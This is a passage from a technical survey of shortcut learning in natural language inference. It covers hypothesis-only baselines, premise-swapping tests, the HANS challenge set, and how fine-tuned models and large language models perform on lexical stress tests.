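| Recast | DPR (what a pronoun refers to) | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier beat guessing on six datasets. On the other four, it gave every example the same label. The paper reports no clear trend by method of construction, but the two elicited datasets had gains of about 35 and 20 points, and SPR was the only other dataset with a gain above 7. This fits the view that sentences written to order contain the most clues to the label, though that view doesn't explain the gain on SPR.

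SPR's hypotheses include "Experts were sentient", which is true, and "The campaign was sentient", which is false. A person could label both without the premise, and so could a classifier that had learned which nouns refer to people. The paper treats this as a different kind of bias, because the classifier is using a fact about the world. It also cites an earlier proposal by Oren Glickman and Ido Dagan that a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable. "Paris is the capital of France" would then be a poor test sentence, since a reader accepts it whatever the premise is. World knowledge is a weaker defence of the MultiNLI scores, because hypotheses that begin with "They wanted to" are usually neutral as a result of how the workers wrote them.

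### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues next used fastText to divide the test sets. The easy subset has the examples that fastText labelled correctly from the hypothesis, and the hard subset has the rest. They trained three well-known NLI models on complete pairs and scored each model on both subsets. The models were DAM (Decomposable Attention Model), ESIM and DIIN (Densely Interactive Inference Network). These are their results on the matched MultiNLI test set:

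| Model | All examples (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAM | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 | 29.5 |
| ESIM | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 | 26.9 |
| DIIN | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 | 23.5 |

A model's overall score is the average of its two subset scores, weighted by the size of the subsets. If *p* is the easy share of the test set, DAM's scores give

85.3*p* + 55.8(1 − *p*) = 72.0

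*p* = (72.0 − 55.8) / (85.3 − 55.8) = 16.2 / 29.5 ≈ 0.55

The scores of ESIM and DIIN also imply that 55% of the examples are easy. This is close to fastText's accuracy because the easy examples are the ones fastText got right.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models owed most of their success to the easy examples and relied heavily on artifacts. About 65% of DAM's correct answers were on easy examples. But a model that was equally accurate on easy and hard examples would still have 55% of its correct answers on easy ones, because there are more of them.

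The scores also show that the models used more than the hypothesis. A model that only copied fastText's answers would score 100% on the easy subset and 0% on the hard one, where DAM scored 55.8%. A better hypothesis-only classifier could get some of the hard examples right, but even the T5 model reached 61.7% on MultiNLI as a whole, 10 points below DAM and 15 below DIIN.

A rough calculation shows how much copying would produce these gaps. Suppose DAM copied fastText's answer on a random fraction *q* of the examples, and on the rest used both sentences, with the same accuracy *a* on easy and hard ones. It would score *q* + (1 − *q*)*a* on the easy subset and (1 − *q*)*a* on the hard one. The difference between the two scores is *q*, so DAM would have copied on 29.5% of the examples, and *a* would be 55.8/70.5, or about 79%. By the same calculation, DIIN would have copied on less than a quarter.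 A real model probably doesn't switch between two methods like this, and it may combine a clue with evidence from the premise in the same example.

The calculation also assumes that easy and hard examples differ only in their clues, which is doubtful. Gururangan and colleagues noted that the easy examples include real inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". A model that has learned that dogs are animals should do well on them. Disputed labels probably make the hard subset harder too. When the checkers outvoted the writer of a hypothesis, its clues still pointed to the writer's label, so fastText would tend to get the example wrong. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested OLMo 3 32B, a large language model, without fine-tuning it on MultiNLI, and it still did better on their easy subset (93.6%) than on their hard one (87.4%).

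Some of the gap therefore has causes other than shortcuts, and the subset scores cannot show how much. The hard subset still contains clues, since it leaves out only the examples that one simple classifier got right.

### Whether models with the premise ignore it

A hypothesis-only classifier is trained on different inputs from the models that top the leaderboards. Its success shows that the hypotheses contain clues to the label, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that it doesn't show that other models use them. Researchers usually test whether a model uses a clue by giving it new examples in which following the clue leads to the wrong answer.

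Tsuchiya tested this more directly by replacing every word of the premise with a symbol for an unknown word. The accuracy of two LSTM models trained on complete SNLI pairs fell from 76.8% to 54.1% and from 81.4% to 48.6%, still well above the 34% for guessing. On Tsuchiya's own easy subset, they scored 66.0% and 56.7% with the premise blanked out. Tsuchiya concluded that on easy examples, the models were predicting the label from the hypothesis rather than performing inference.

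Tsuchiya's figures don't support a conclusion that strong. With the premise restored, the first model's accuracy rose by 22 points on the easy subset and 24 on the hard one, and the second model's rose by 33 and 31. The premise therefore helped about as much on easy examples as on hard ones. Elazar and colleagues also object to removing part of the input from a model trained on all of it. The model wasn't trained on partial input, so its answers may reflect how unfamiliar the input is. It may rely on clues that it would override if it had a premise.

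Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, avoided this problem by giving the model a new premise. They chose SNLI test examples that were likely to contain clues, because a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled them correctly. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, but kept the hypothesis. In one example, the original premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the new premise, she rides the ox through the Sahara, so the correct label becomes entailment. A model that relied on clues in the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong.

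Srikanth and Rudinger made 50 examples of each of the six possible changes from one of the three labels to another. One of them edited the premises, and the other labelled the new pairs without knowing the original or intended label. Their agreement was 0.78 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. For three equally common labels, this means that they agreed on about 85% of the pairs.

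RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on the ordinary SNLI training data, got about 73% of the edited pairs right. A bag-of-words model given both sentences got 16%, so simple word patterns in the new premises did not reveal the labels. RoBERTa got about 75% right on another 300 edited examples. These came from a related task in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

RoBERTa scored highest when the label changed from contradiction to entailment (90%) and lowest when it changed from neutral to entailment (42%). It scored 76% to 78% on the other four changes. With only 50 examples of each change, the 42% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, but it is well below the other scores. RoBERTa may have kept treating an added motive or detail as a sign of a neutral pair even when the new premise confirmed that motive or detail.

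Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that models might be ignoring the premise, but doesn't prove that they are. Their results support this, although the model's accuracy was much lower on the edited pairs (73%) than on ordinary SNLI examples (91%). Doubtful labels among the edited pairs may explain part of the drop.

Elazar and colleagues devised an automatic test for many models. They took examples that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another example chosen at random. The new premise usually has nothing to do with the hypothesis, so the correct label is neutral, and a model that uses the premise should change its answer. For instance, the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" might follow the premise "The dog barked." They checked 50 of the new MultiNLI pairs by hand, and all 50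 were neutral. They left out SNLI, where only 70% were neutral. Many SNLI captions describe a man or a woman, so two unrelated sentences can look like conflicting descriptions of the same person.

The twelve fine-tuned models changed 46.9% to 81.8% of their answers on MultiNLI, but at least 97% on RTE and at least 97.8% on WANLI, a 2022 dataset that crowdworkers and a language model produced together. Hypothesis-only models had also beaten guessing by much less on RTE and WANLI than on MultiNLI. DeBERTa-large scored 91.3% on MultiNLI but kept its answer for 31.4% of the swapped pairs, so high accuracy did not guarantee that a model used the premise. In five of the six model families, the larger version changed its answer less often than the smaller one.

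For reading comprehension, the hypothesis-only comparison would have been misleading, because strong clues in one part of the input were a poor guide to whether models ignored the other part. On SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about short passages, DeBERTa-large scored 98.5% when trained on random passages with the answers inserted. But the version trained on the real passages changed 98.0% of its answers when it received a different passage.

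Elazar and colleagues also tested GPT-3 by prompting it. Without worked examples, it changed 92.9% of its MultiNLI answers. With nine worked examples, its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, but it changed only 62.0% of its answers. They suggested that GPT-3 may have memorised test examples during training. Another possible explanation is that without worked examples it answered "neutral" too readily, which would raise its score because neutral is correct for the swapped pairs.

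A model can keep the same answer even if it used the premise. It could find no match between two unrelated sentences and call them a contradiction, which would leave its answer unchanged if the original pair was also a contradiction. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model understood either sentence. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could do well by checking whether the sentences share words, since random pairs rarely share many.

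Both studies included RoBERTa-base, which labeled about 73% of Srikanth and Rudinger's edited pairs correctly and changed its answer for 73.4% of Elazar and colleagues' swapped MultiNLI pairs. These figures measure different things on different datasets, and Elazar and colleagues trained their models for ten passes through the data instead of two. Still, the studies seem to differ more in emphasis than in evidence. RoBERTa used the premise in most cases, but it also made many errors of the kind we would expect if clues in the hypothesis sometimes outweighed the premise.

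Large language models can neglect the premise because of what they learned in pretraining. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the main statement of each premise with a random one about the same people or things, then tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on the resulting pairs. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas." The models, now several years old, were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to label such a pair an entailment if they had separately labeled the hypothesis true. Removing the clues that workers left in a dataset would not have prevented these errors.

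### Why a failed test does not show that a dataset is clean

Models can sometimes do well on a dataset without reasoning, even if a hypothesis-only classifier does no better than guessing. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two versions of SNLI to show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. For one, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot beat chance on this version, because every hypothesis appears equally often with each label, but a model with both texts can score 100% by reading the label in the premise.

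A classifier trained only on premises would expose that trick, so the other version hides the label from both kinds of test. Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and made the label depend on the combination:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
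| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains all three labels, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. The two together determine it, and a model can learn the nine combinations without understanding any English.

Real data can contain patterns like this. Feng and colleagues' BERT classifier scored 88.3% on SNLI with both sentences and 70.1% with only the hypothesis. When they added only the premise's last noun to the hypothesis, accuracy rose to 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the hypothesis-only version's errors. In one example that version got wrong, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The two don't conflict, but in similar training examples, children smile at cameras and the label is contradiction.

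Feng and colleagues counted such patterns as artifacts because the extra noun looks useless to a person, but some of the gain may be more legitimate. In another of their examples, the noun "train" helped the classifier accept the hypothesis that a boy was playing with toys, and the train in the full premise is a toy.

A hypothesis-only classifier can also fail when the hypothesis contains all the information needed to predict the label. In DPR, one of the ten datasets above, the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" becomes the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient." Only the pronoun changes, so a person could often judge the hypothesis without the premise. The classifier still scored 50% because it was too weak to use the information. Its failure therefore does not show that the premise was necessary.

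Researchers still make the inference that Feng and colleagues warned against. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two Gemma models with 27 billion parameters had F1 scores of 21% to 29% when given only the hypotheses. F1 combines the share of a label's examples that a model finds with how often the model is right when it gives that label. Because the scores were below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts and requires reasoning over both sentences.

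The low scores are evidence that these two models found no easy clues in the hypotheses, but they don't rule out patterns that involve both sentences. A score below 33.3% is not extra evidence. If the F1 score is an average over three equally common labels, a model that always answered "neutral" would score about 17%. "Neutral" is a sensible answer when there is no premise, and a model could give it even if the hypotheses contained many clues.

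## Assuming entailment when the words match

A classifier given only the hypothesis cannot learn a shortcut that depends on comparing it with the premise. The simplest such shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This is correct for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but wrong if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". A model that uses this shortcut does use the premise, so it can pass Elazar and colleagues' premise-swapping test.

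The shortcut usually works on crowdsourced data, partly because some workers wrote entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise. In MultiNLI's training set, far more pairs fit the shortcut than contradict it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) predicted that models trained on such data would adopt the shortcut. They tested this with a challenge set, a test set designed so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers.

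### Three heuristics, one inside another

McCoy and colleagues defined three versions of the shortcut, which they called heuristics. Each gives the answer "entailment" under a different condition:

| Heuristic | Condition for answering "entailment" | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | All the hypothesis's words are in the premise, in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
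| Subsequence | The hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. "The artist slept" is a clause of its premise, so it is also an unbroken string of words, and all its words are in the premise. The reverse does not hold. "The actor danced" is an unbroken string but not a grammatical unit, because "the actor" belongs with "near" and the subject of "danced" is the doctor. The words of "The doctor paid the actor" are all in its premise, but not as an unbroken string.

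Each of the three versions also corresponds to a different type of model. A model that ignores word order could learn only the lexical overlap heuristic. A recurrent network, which processes neighbouring words one after another, seemed likely to learn the subsequence heuristic, and a model that receives the sentence's grammatical structure seemed likely to learn the constituent heuristic.

### How the HANS test set works

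McCoy and colleagues generated the challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), from templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps for nouns, verbs and other words. For each heuristic, they wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each of the 30 templates produced 1,000 sentence pairs, and the correct label is entailment for half of the 30,000 pairs.

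One subsequence template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". For example, "The lawyer by the actor ran" does not entail "The actor ran". The researchers kept the three groups separate, so no hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is an unbroken string of words from its premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence group is a complete grammatical unit in its premise.

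They also tried to rule out other ways of getting the examples right or wrong. A model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read, so the researchers chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject of any of the verbs, and the object of any verb that takes one. A model might also fail because its training data never included a verb in the necessary construction. To recognize that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", it must have learned that a clause can follow "believed". HANS therefore uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction the template needs.

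HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the difference between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, so "The actor helped the judge" is neutral. But a reader would normally take the premise to suggest that the actor didn't help the judge, and MultiNLI's annotators might have called the pair a contradiction. The researchers took each model's highest-scoring label of the three and counted neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the probabilities of those two labels made little difference, since the models nearly always gave one label more than half of the total probability. Merging the two labels before training also gave similar results.

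Random guessing between the two labels would score 50% on every part of HANS. A model that guessed at random among its three original labels would score about 67% on the non-entailment half, because neutral and contradiction both count as correct there.

### Results for four models trained on MultiNLI

McCoy and colleagues trained DAM, ESIM, SPINN and the smaller version of BERT on MultiNLI. DAM ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a grammatical analysis it receives as input. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

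| Model | MultiNLI | Entailment: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Non-entailment: overlap / subsequence / constituent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAM | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. Their accuracy was nearly perfect where that was correct and mostly below 10% where it was not. BERT averaged about 55% on HANS, with 97% on the half where "entailment" was correct and 12% on the other half. An overall HANS score near 50% is therefore hard to interpret without the scores for each half, because guessing would produce a similar result.

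BERT made more errors on some templates than on others. It scored 0% on passives and on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators." It scored 39% on conjunctions, where the correct answer was to reject, for example, "The presidents saw the tourists" after "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists."

The 39% overstates how well BERT handled conjunctions. BERT answered "entailment" for 61% of the invalid inferences and 77% of the valid ones, such as inferring "The secretaries saw the actors" from "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors", a difference of only 16 points. It did better with words that introduce a clause. It always accepted valid inferences such as "The banker ran" from a sentence beginning "Because the banker ran", and it rejected half of the hypotheses taken from a clause with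 a word like "unless" or "if". But it never rejected a hypothesis taken from the main clause of such a sentence, even though "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" does not entail that the doctors resigned.

McCoy and colleagues described these results as consistent with the heuristics, and HANS alone cannot support a much stronger claim. Every HANS hypothesis consists of words from its premise, so the set has no low-overlap pairs for comparison. A model that answered "entailment" for any short, plain sentence about lawyers and actors would get the same scores. Under either explanation, the model would not be using the sentences' grammar to decide.

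### How people did on the same examples

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on part of HANS to check whether the examples were too hard. On average, 95 Mechanical Turk workers scored 76%, and three linguists who did not know the project scored 97%. The researchers had excluded another 105 workers for missing at least one of ten very easy control questions, such as whether a sentence entails itself.

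The workers did much worse than the 92% Nangia and Bowman had measured on MultiNLI, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that HANS is harder for people. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since the 92% is the accuracy of a majority vote among five workers. But some of the sentences are difficult. In an older experiment that the paper cites, people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said that Jerry had played the violin.

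The workers scored 75% when the answer was entailment and 77% when it was not. If they had been relying on matching words, they would have done much better on the entailment half, as BERT did.

### Adding similar examples to the training data

The models might have failed because they could not represent the relevant grammar, or because MultiNLI too rarely required them to use it. To distinguish between these explanations, McCoy and colleagues retrained each model on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new examples, which were built from the same 30 templates as HANS but did not appear in it. This enlarged the training set by about 8%.

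BERT and ESIM then scored about 100% on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90%. BERT's MultiNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. DAM scored only 26% on the non-entailment cases for lexical overlap, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. DAM has no information about word order, so it cannot distinguish "The senators mentioned the artist" from "The artist mentioned the senators" however many examples it is trained on.

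The models could have reached these scores by memorising which template goes with which label. The researchers therefore ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the 30 templates out of the added data and tested the models on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results.

| Templates left out of the added data | Correct label | Trained on MultiNLI only (%) | With the other templates added (%) |
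| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverbs such as "probably" | non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| Adverbs such as "certainly" | entailment | 100 | 96 |
| Phrases such as "behind the manager" | non-entailment | 25 | 97 |
| Phrases such as "by the actor" | entailment | 100 | 100 |
| Clauses after verbs such as "said" | non-entailment | 22 | 98 |
| Clauses after verbs such as "remembered" | entailment | 99 | 43 |
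| Clauses after words such as "unless" | non-entailment | 50 | 100 |
| Clauses after words such as "because" | entailment | 100 | 3 |
| Passives with the roles reversed | non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Passives with the roles kept | entailment | 100 | 0 |

The adverb results are a real success, because BERT learned to treat "probably" and "certainly" differently even though the added data contained neither adverb template. It also handled the extra phrases correctly under both labels. The 100% for "unless" is less impressive, because BERT, which had tended to answer "entailment", now answered "non-entailment" for nearly everything after "because" as well.

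BERT's failure to learn was clearest with passive sentences. The researchers left out each of the two passive templates in a separate experiment, so the added data always included the other one. BERT gave the omitted passives the same label as the included ones, whether that was entailment or non-entailment. It had apparently learned to associate passive premises with a label, without learning who does what to whom in a passive sentence.

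The added examples also helped on a test set that has little in common with HANS. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues had published this set of comparison pairs in 2018. In one pair, a cat "is not more nasty than" a dog, and the hypothesis swaps the animals. When the hypothesis didn't follow, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggested that short pairs benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

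The retraining results suggest that the problem was mostly the data. ESIM and BERT could learn the distinctions but had not learned them from MultiNLI. Yoav Goldberg had also found that the same pretrained BERT was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on a much smaller corpus had removed that ability. BERT probably still had the information when it scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, but nothing in MultiNLI had made clear that it mattered for inference.

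Architecture still played some part. DAM could not learn the word-order cases. SPINN did somewhat better than DAM and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent cases after training on the same data. MultiNLI must therefore contain a little evidence against the heuristics, and SPINN's grammatical input made that evidence easier to use. BERT's advantage over the older models could come from its architecture or its pretraining, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

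### Larger encoders

Later in 2019, Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, compared the two sizes of BERT. The larger version was less than two points better on MultiNLI (85.8%, compared with 84.2%), but its accuracy on the non-entailment cases of HANS was far higher. It rose from 55% to 83% for lexical overlap, from 9% to 31% for subsequences and from about 23% to 45% for constituents. (The paper's summary gives 4.9% for the smaller model on constituents, which must be a mistake, because its scores on the five templates average 22.9%.)

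The larger model rejected 99% of the hypotheses that swapped subject and object, and 90% of those that repeated a clause following a verb like "said". It still scored 0% on sentences with "or", judging that "The actor helped the lawyers" follows from "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author." It also did badly on sentences that mislead people at first reading, such as "When the students fought the secretary ran", which does not mean that the students fought the secretary.

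Even the smaller BERT rejected 73% of the swaps in this study, whereas McCoy and colleagues had measured 0% for the same kind of model. Two training runs with nearly equal MultiNLI scores can differ this much on HANS, so a single run is weak evidence about any one template. The smaller BERT's average over all of HANS differed less, at about 55% in the original study and about 64% in this one. Later studies found lower averages. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained the smaller BERT ten times and got 52% on HANS, with the model answering "entailment" for about 95% of the pairs. In *UNMASK* (2026), the smaller BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and again 52% on HANS.

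### Large language models

Large language models (LLMs) can do the task from a written instruction, without training on MultiNLI. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight of them on 3,000 HANS examples for each heuristic. GPT-4 correctly classified all of the non-entailment cases for lexical overlap, 74% for subsequences and 80% for constituents. The others were much less accurate overall. Llama 2 13B scored 42%, 6% and 1% on the same three groups, so a model never fine-tuned on MultiNLI could still show the same pattern as BERT.

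Prompting models to reason step by step did not reliably prevent the error. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro labeled the pair "entailment", and its output described the hypothesis as restating the same idea. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's constituent score to 94% but lowered its subsequence score to 61%.

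Worked examples in the prompt made some models worse. With three examples from MultiNLI, Llama 2 70B's accuracy on the non-entailment cases fell from an average of 43% to 3%, and another model, ChatGLM3-6B, answered "entailment" for every HANS pair. In *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3.1 and Mistral models instead did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with a few. The source of the examples may explain the difference. *Lost in Inference* seems to have used examples from HANS itself, which would show a model that matching words don't guarantee entailment. Three random MultiNLI pairs would rarely show that.

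The two studies also reached different conclusions about the effect of model size. Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless the prompt asks for reasoning, but their GPT-4 results are hard to reconcile with that. Madaan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with size in both model families, up to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They found almost no HANS text in the data they used to train two models of their own, so memorisation of test examples probably does not explain the improvement.

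Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS, both without worked examples and with five, which was 30 points higher than their fine-tuned BERT. GPT-4o scored 91% on MultiNLI, but it was prompted for only "yes" or "no", so this score is probably not comparable with those on the three-label task.

Fine-tuning a newer model on MultiNLI still produces the old imbalance. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MultiNLI. Both models reached at least 92% on MultiNLI, as high as the best leaderboard entries of 2022, but got less than half of the non-entailment cases in HANS right. The HANS figures in the table are averages over the three heuristics.

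| Model | MultiNLI (%) | HANS, entailment (%) | HANS, non-entailment (%) | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, smaller version, fine-tuned | 84 | 97 | 12 | McCoy and colleagues |
| BERT, smaller version, fine-tuned | 84 | 99 | 29 | Chien and Kalita |
| BERT, larger version, fine-tuned | 86 | 96 | 53 | Chien and Kalita |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 54 | 98 | 16 | Yuan and colleagues |
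| GPT-4, prompted | 86 | 96 | 85 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 92 | 100 | 39 | Gao and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 93 | 99 | 45 | Gao and colleagues |

GPT-4 and the larger BERT have the same MultiNLI score, but GPT-4 scores 32 points higher on the half of HANS where the words match but entailment doesn't hold. Llama 3.1 8B beats GPT-4 by six points on MultiNLI but trails it by 46 on that half of HANS. Some of GPT-4's advantage must come from its size and pretraining. GPT-4 also wasn't trained on MultiNLI, where it could have learned the shortcut, and these figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

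Some very small models tested in 2026 still scored close to 50% on HANS when researchers did nothing to discourage shortcuts. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) trained two models with fewer than 500 million parameters to imitate larger ones. With the standard method, both scored about 82% on MultiNLI and 52% on HANS. Their own method, which adds paraphrased examples and gives more weight to examples on which the larger model's predictions stay steady, raised the HANS scores to 61% and 55%. With 50,000 training examples, the scores reached 68% and 66%. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a HANS score of 52% for Gemma 3 1B, prompted with worked examples. Without separate scores for the two halves of HANS, we can't tell whether Gemma was matching words or guessing.

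None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Those models are much stronger than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they probably get most of HANS right. HANS would now be more useful for testing small or newly fine-tuned models.

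## Failures on simple examples

Crowdworkers scored only 76% on HANS, so some of its sentences are hard for people too. Other researchers built tests that people find about as easy as the standard test sets, or easier. Models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI still lost much of their accuracy when a single word changed or when the hypothesis gained a phrase that didn't change its meaning. They also made logically inconsistent predictions when the premise and hypothesis were swapped.

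### Changing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, made hypotheses by replacing one word or short phrase in premises from SNLI's training set. Replacing a word with a synonym gives an entailment, so "A little girl is very sad" entails "A little girl is very unhappy." Replacing it with a word that excludes the original gives a contradiction, such as changing the saxophone a man is holding to an electric guitar. This counts as a contradiction even though a man could hold both, because SNLI's labels are based on the assumption that the caption mentions whatever is most prominent in the scene.

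Every replacement word also occurs in SNLI's training set, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the errors. The researchers used word pairs from Wikipedia to filter out nonsensical replacements, such as "Syria" for "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Three crowdworkers then checked each example. The final set has 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs.

Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy on their test set at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's. They tested DAM, ESIM and a stacked encoder by Yixin Nie and Mohit Bansal, the best single model in the 2017 contest. They also tested KIM, a version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of relations between English words.

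| Model | SNLI test set, trained on SNLI (%) | New test, trained on SNLI (%) | New test, MultiNLI added (%) | New test, SciTail added (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAM | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 | 49.0 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 | 67.7 |
| Stacked encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 | 60.1 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | not tested | not tested |

Excluding KIM, the models scored 11 to 36 points lower on the new test than on the SNLI test. The paper's text gives 33 points as the largest drop, but its results show a drop of 36.0 for DAM with SciTail added. Adding MultiNLI nearly doubled the training data and raised accuracy on the new test by 6 to 14 points. Adding SciTail, which has only about 27,000 examples, made little difference.

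Because 87% of the pairs are contradictions, a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every model in the table. Glockner and colleagues therefore recommended the set only as a supplement to the ordinary test. The low scores still show that the models often missed a contradiction when the two sentences differed by only one word. As on HANS, they probably took the matching words as a sign of entailment.

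The results by type of word support this explanation:

| Type of word | Example | DAM (%) | ESIM (%) | Stacked encoder (%) | KIM (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 97.5 | 99.7 | 86.1 | 92.1 |
| Colours | red, blue | 85.0 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 98.3 |
| Cardinal numbers | five, seven | 53.5 | 75.5 | 53.1 | 93.4 |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 15.2 | 25.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
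| Ordinal numbers | fifth, 16th | 2.1 | 21.0 | 5.4 | 56.6 |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 31.7 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 5.0 |

Synonyms are the only type here usually labeled entailment. A program that looked up each word pair in WordNet got only 70.5% of the synonym examples right, and Glockner and colleagues doubted that the neural models knew more synonyms than WordNet. A model that answered "entailment" whenever most words matched would also score well on these examples.

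Photo captions often mention colours and rarely mention planets, so the models had far more chances to learn that red excludes blue than that Mars excludes Venus. To test this, the researchers counted, for each word pair, the training contradictions with the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis. ESIM scored 40.2% on pairs with no such examples, 70.6% on those with one to four, 91.4% on those with five to nine and 98.5% on those with 100 or more. Common pairs may be easier for other reasons too, but the steep rise suggests that ESIM learned these facts largely one pair at a time.

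Pretrained word embeddings did not solve this problem and may have made it worse. People use "Mexico" and "Peru" in similar sentences, so the two words get similar embeddings, even though being in one country excludes being in the other. DAM, which keeps its embeddings fixed during training, scored 46.2% on contradicting words with moderately similar embeddings (a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.6) and 20.2% on those with nearly identical embeddings (above 0.9).

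### Adding a phrase that changes nothing

Aakanksha Naik and colleagues also started from the stacked encoder in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, which tested six models trained on MultiNLI. They first read 100 of the encoder's errors on the matched development set. They attributed 29% to the two sentences sharing too many or too few words and 13% to negation words, and found no clear cause for 26%. They then wrote programs to generate large test sets, called stress tests, for six of the problems they had found.

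One test added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. Because "true is true" always holds, the longer hypothesis is true in exactly the same situations as the original, so the correct label (entailment, contradiction or neutral) stays the same. A second test added "and false is not true", which also preserves the label, and was designed to check whether the word "not" would mislead the models. A third test added "and true is true" five times to the premise.

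Other tests require some knowledge. The antonym test replaces a noun or adjective with its opposite, such as "failure" with "success" in the phrase "had justified itself by failure", and the label is always contradiction. The number test uses sentences from algebra problems. For example, if Tim has 350 pounds of cement, it follows that Tim has less than 750 pounds.

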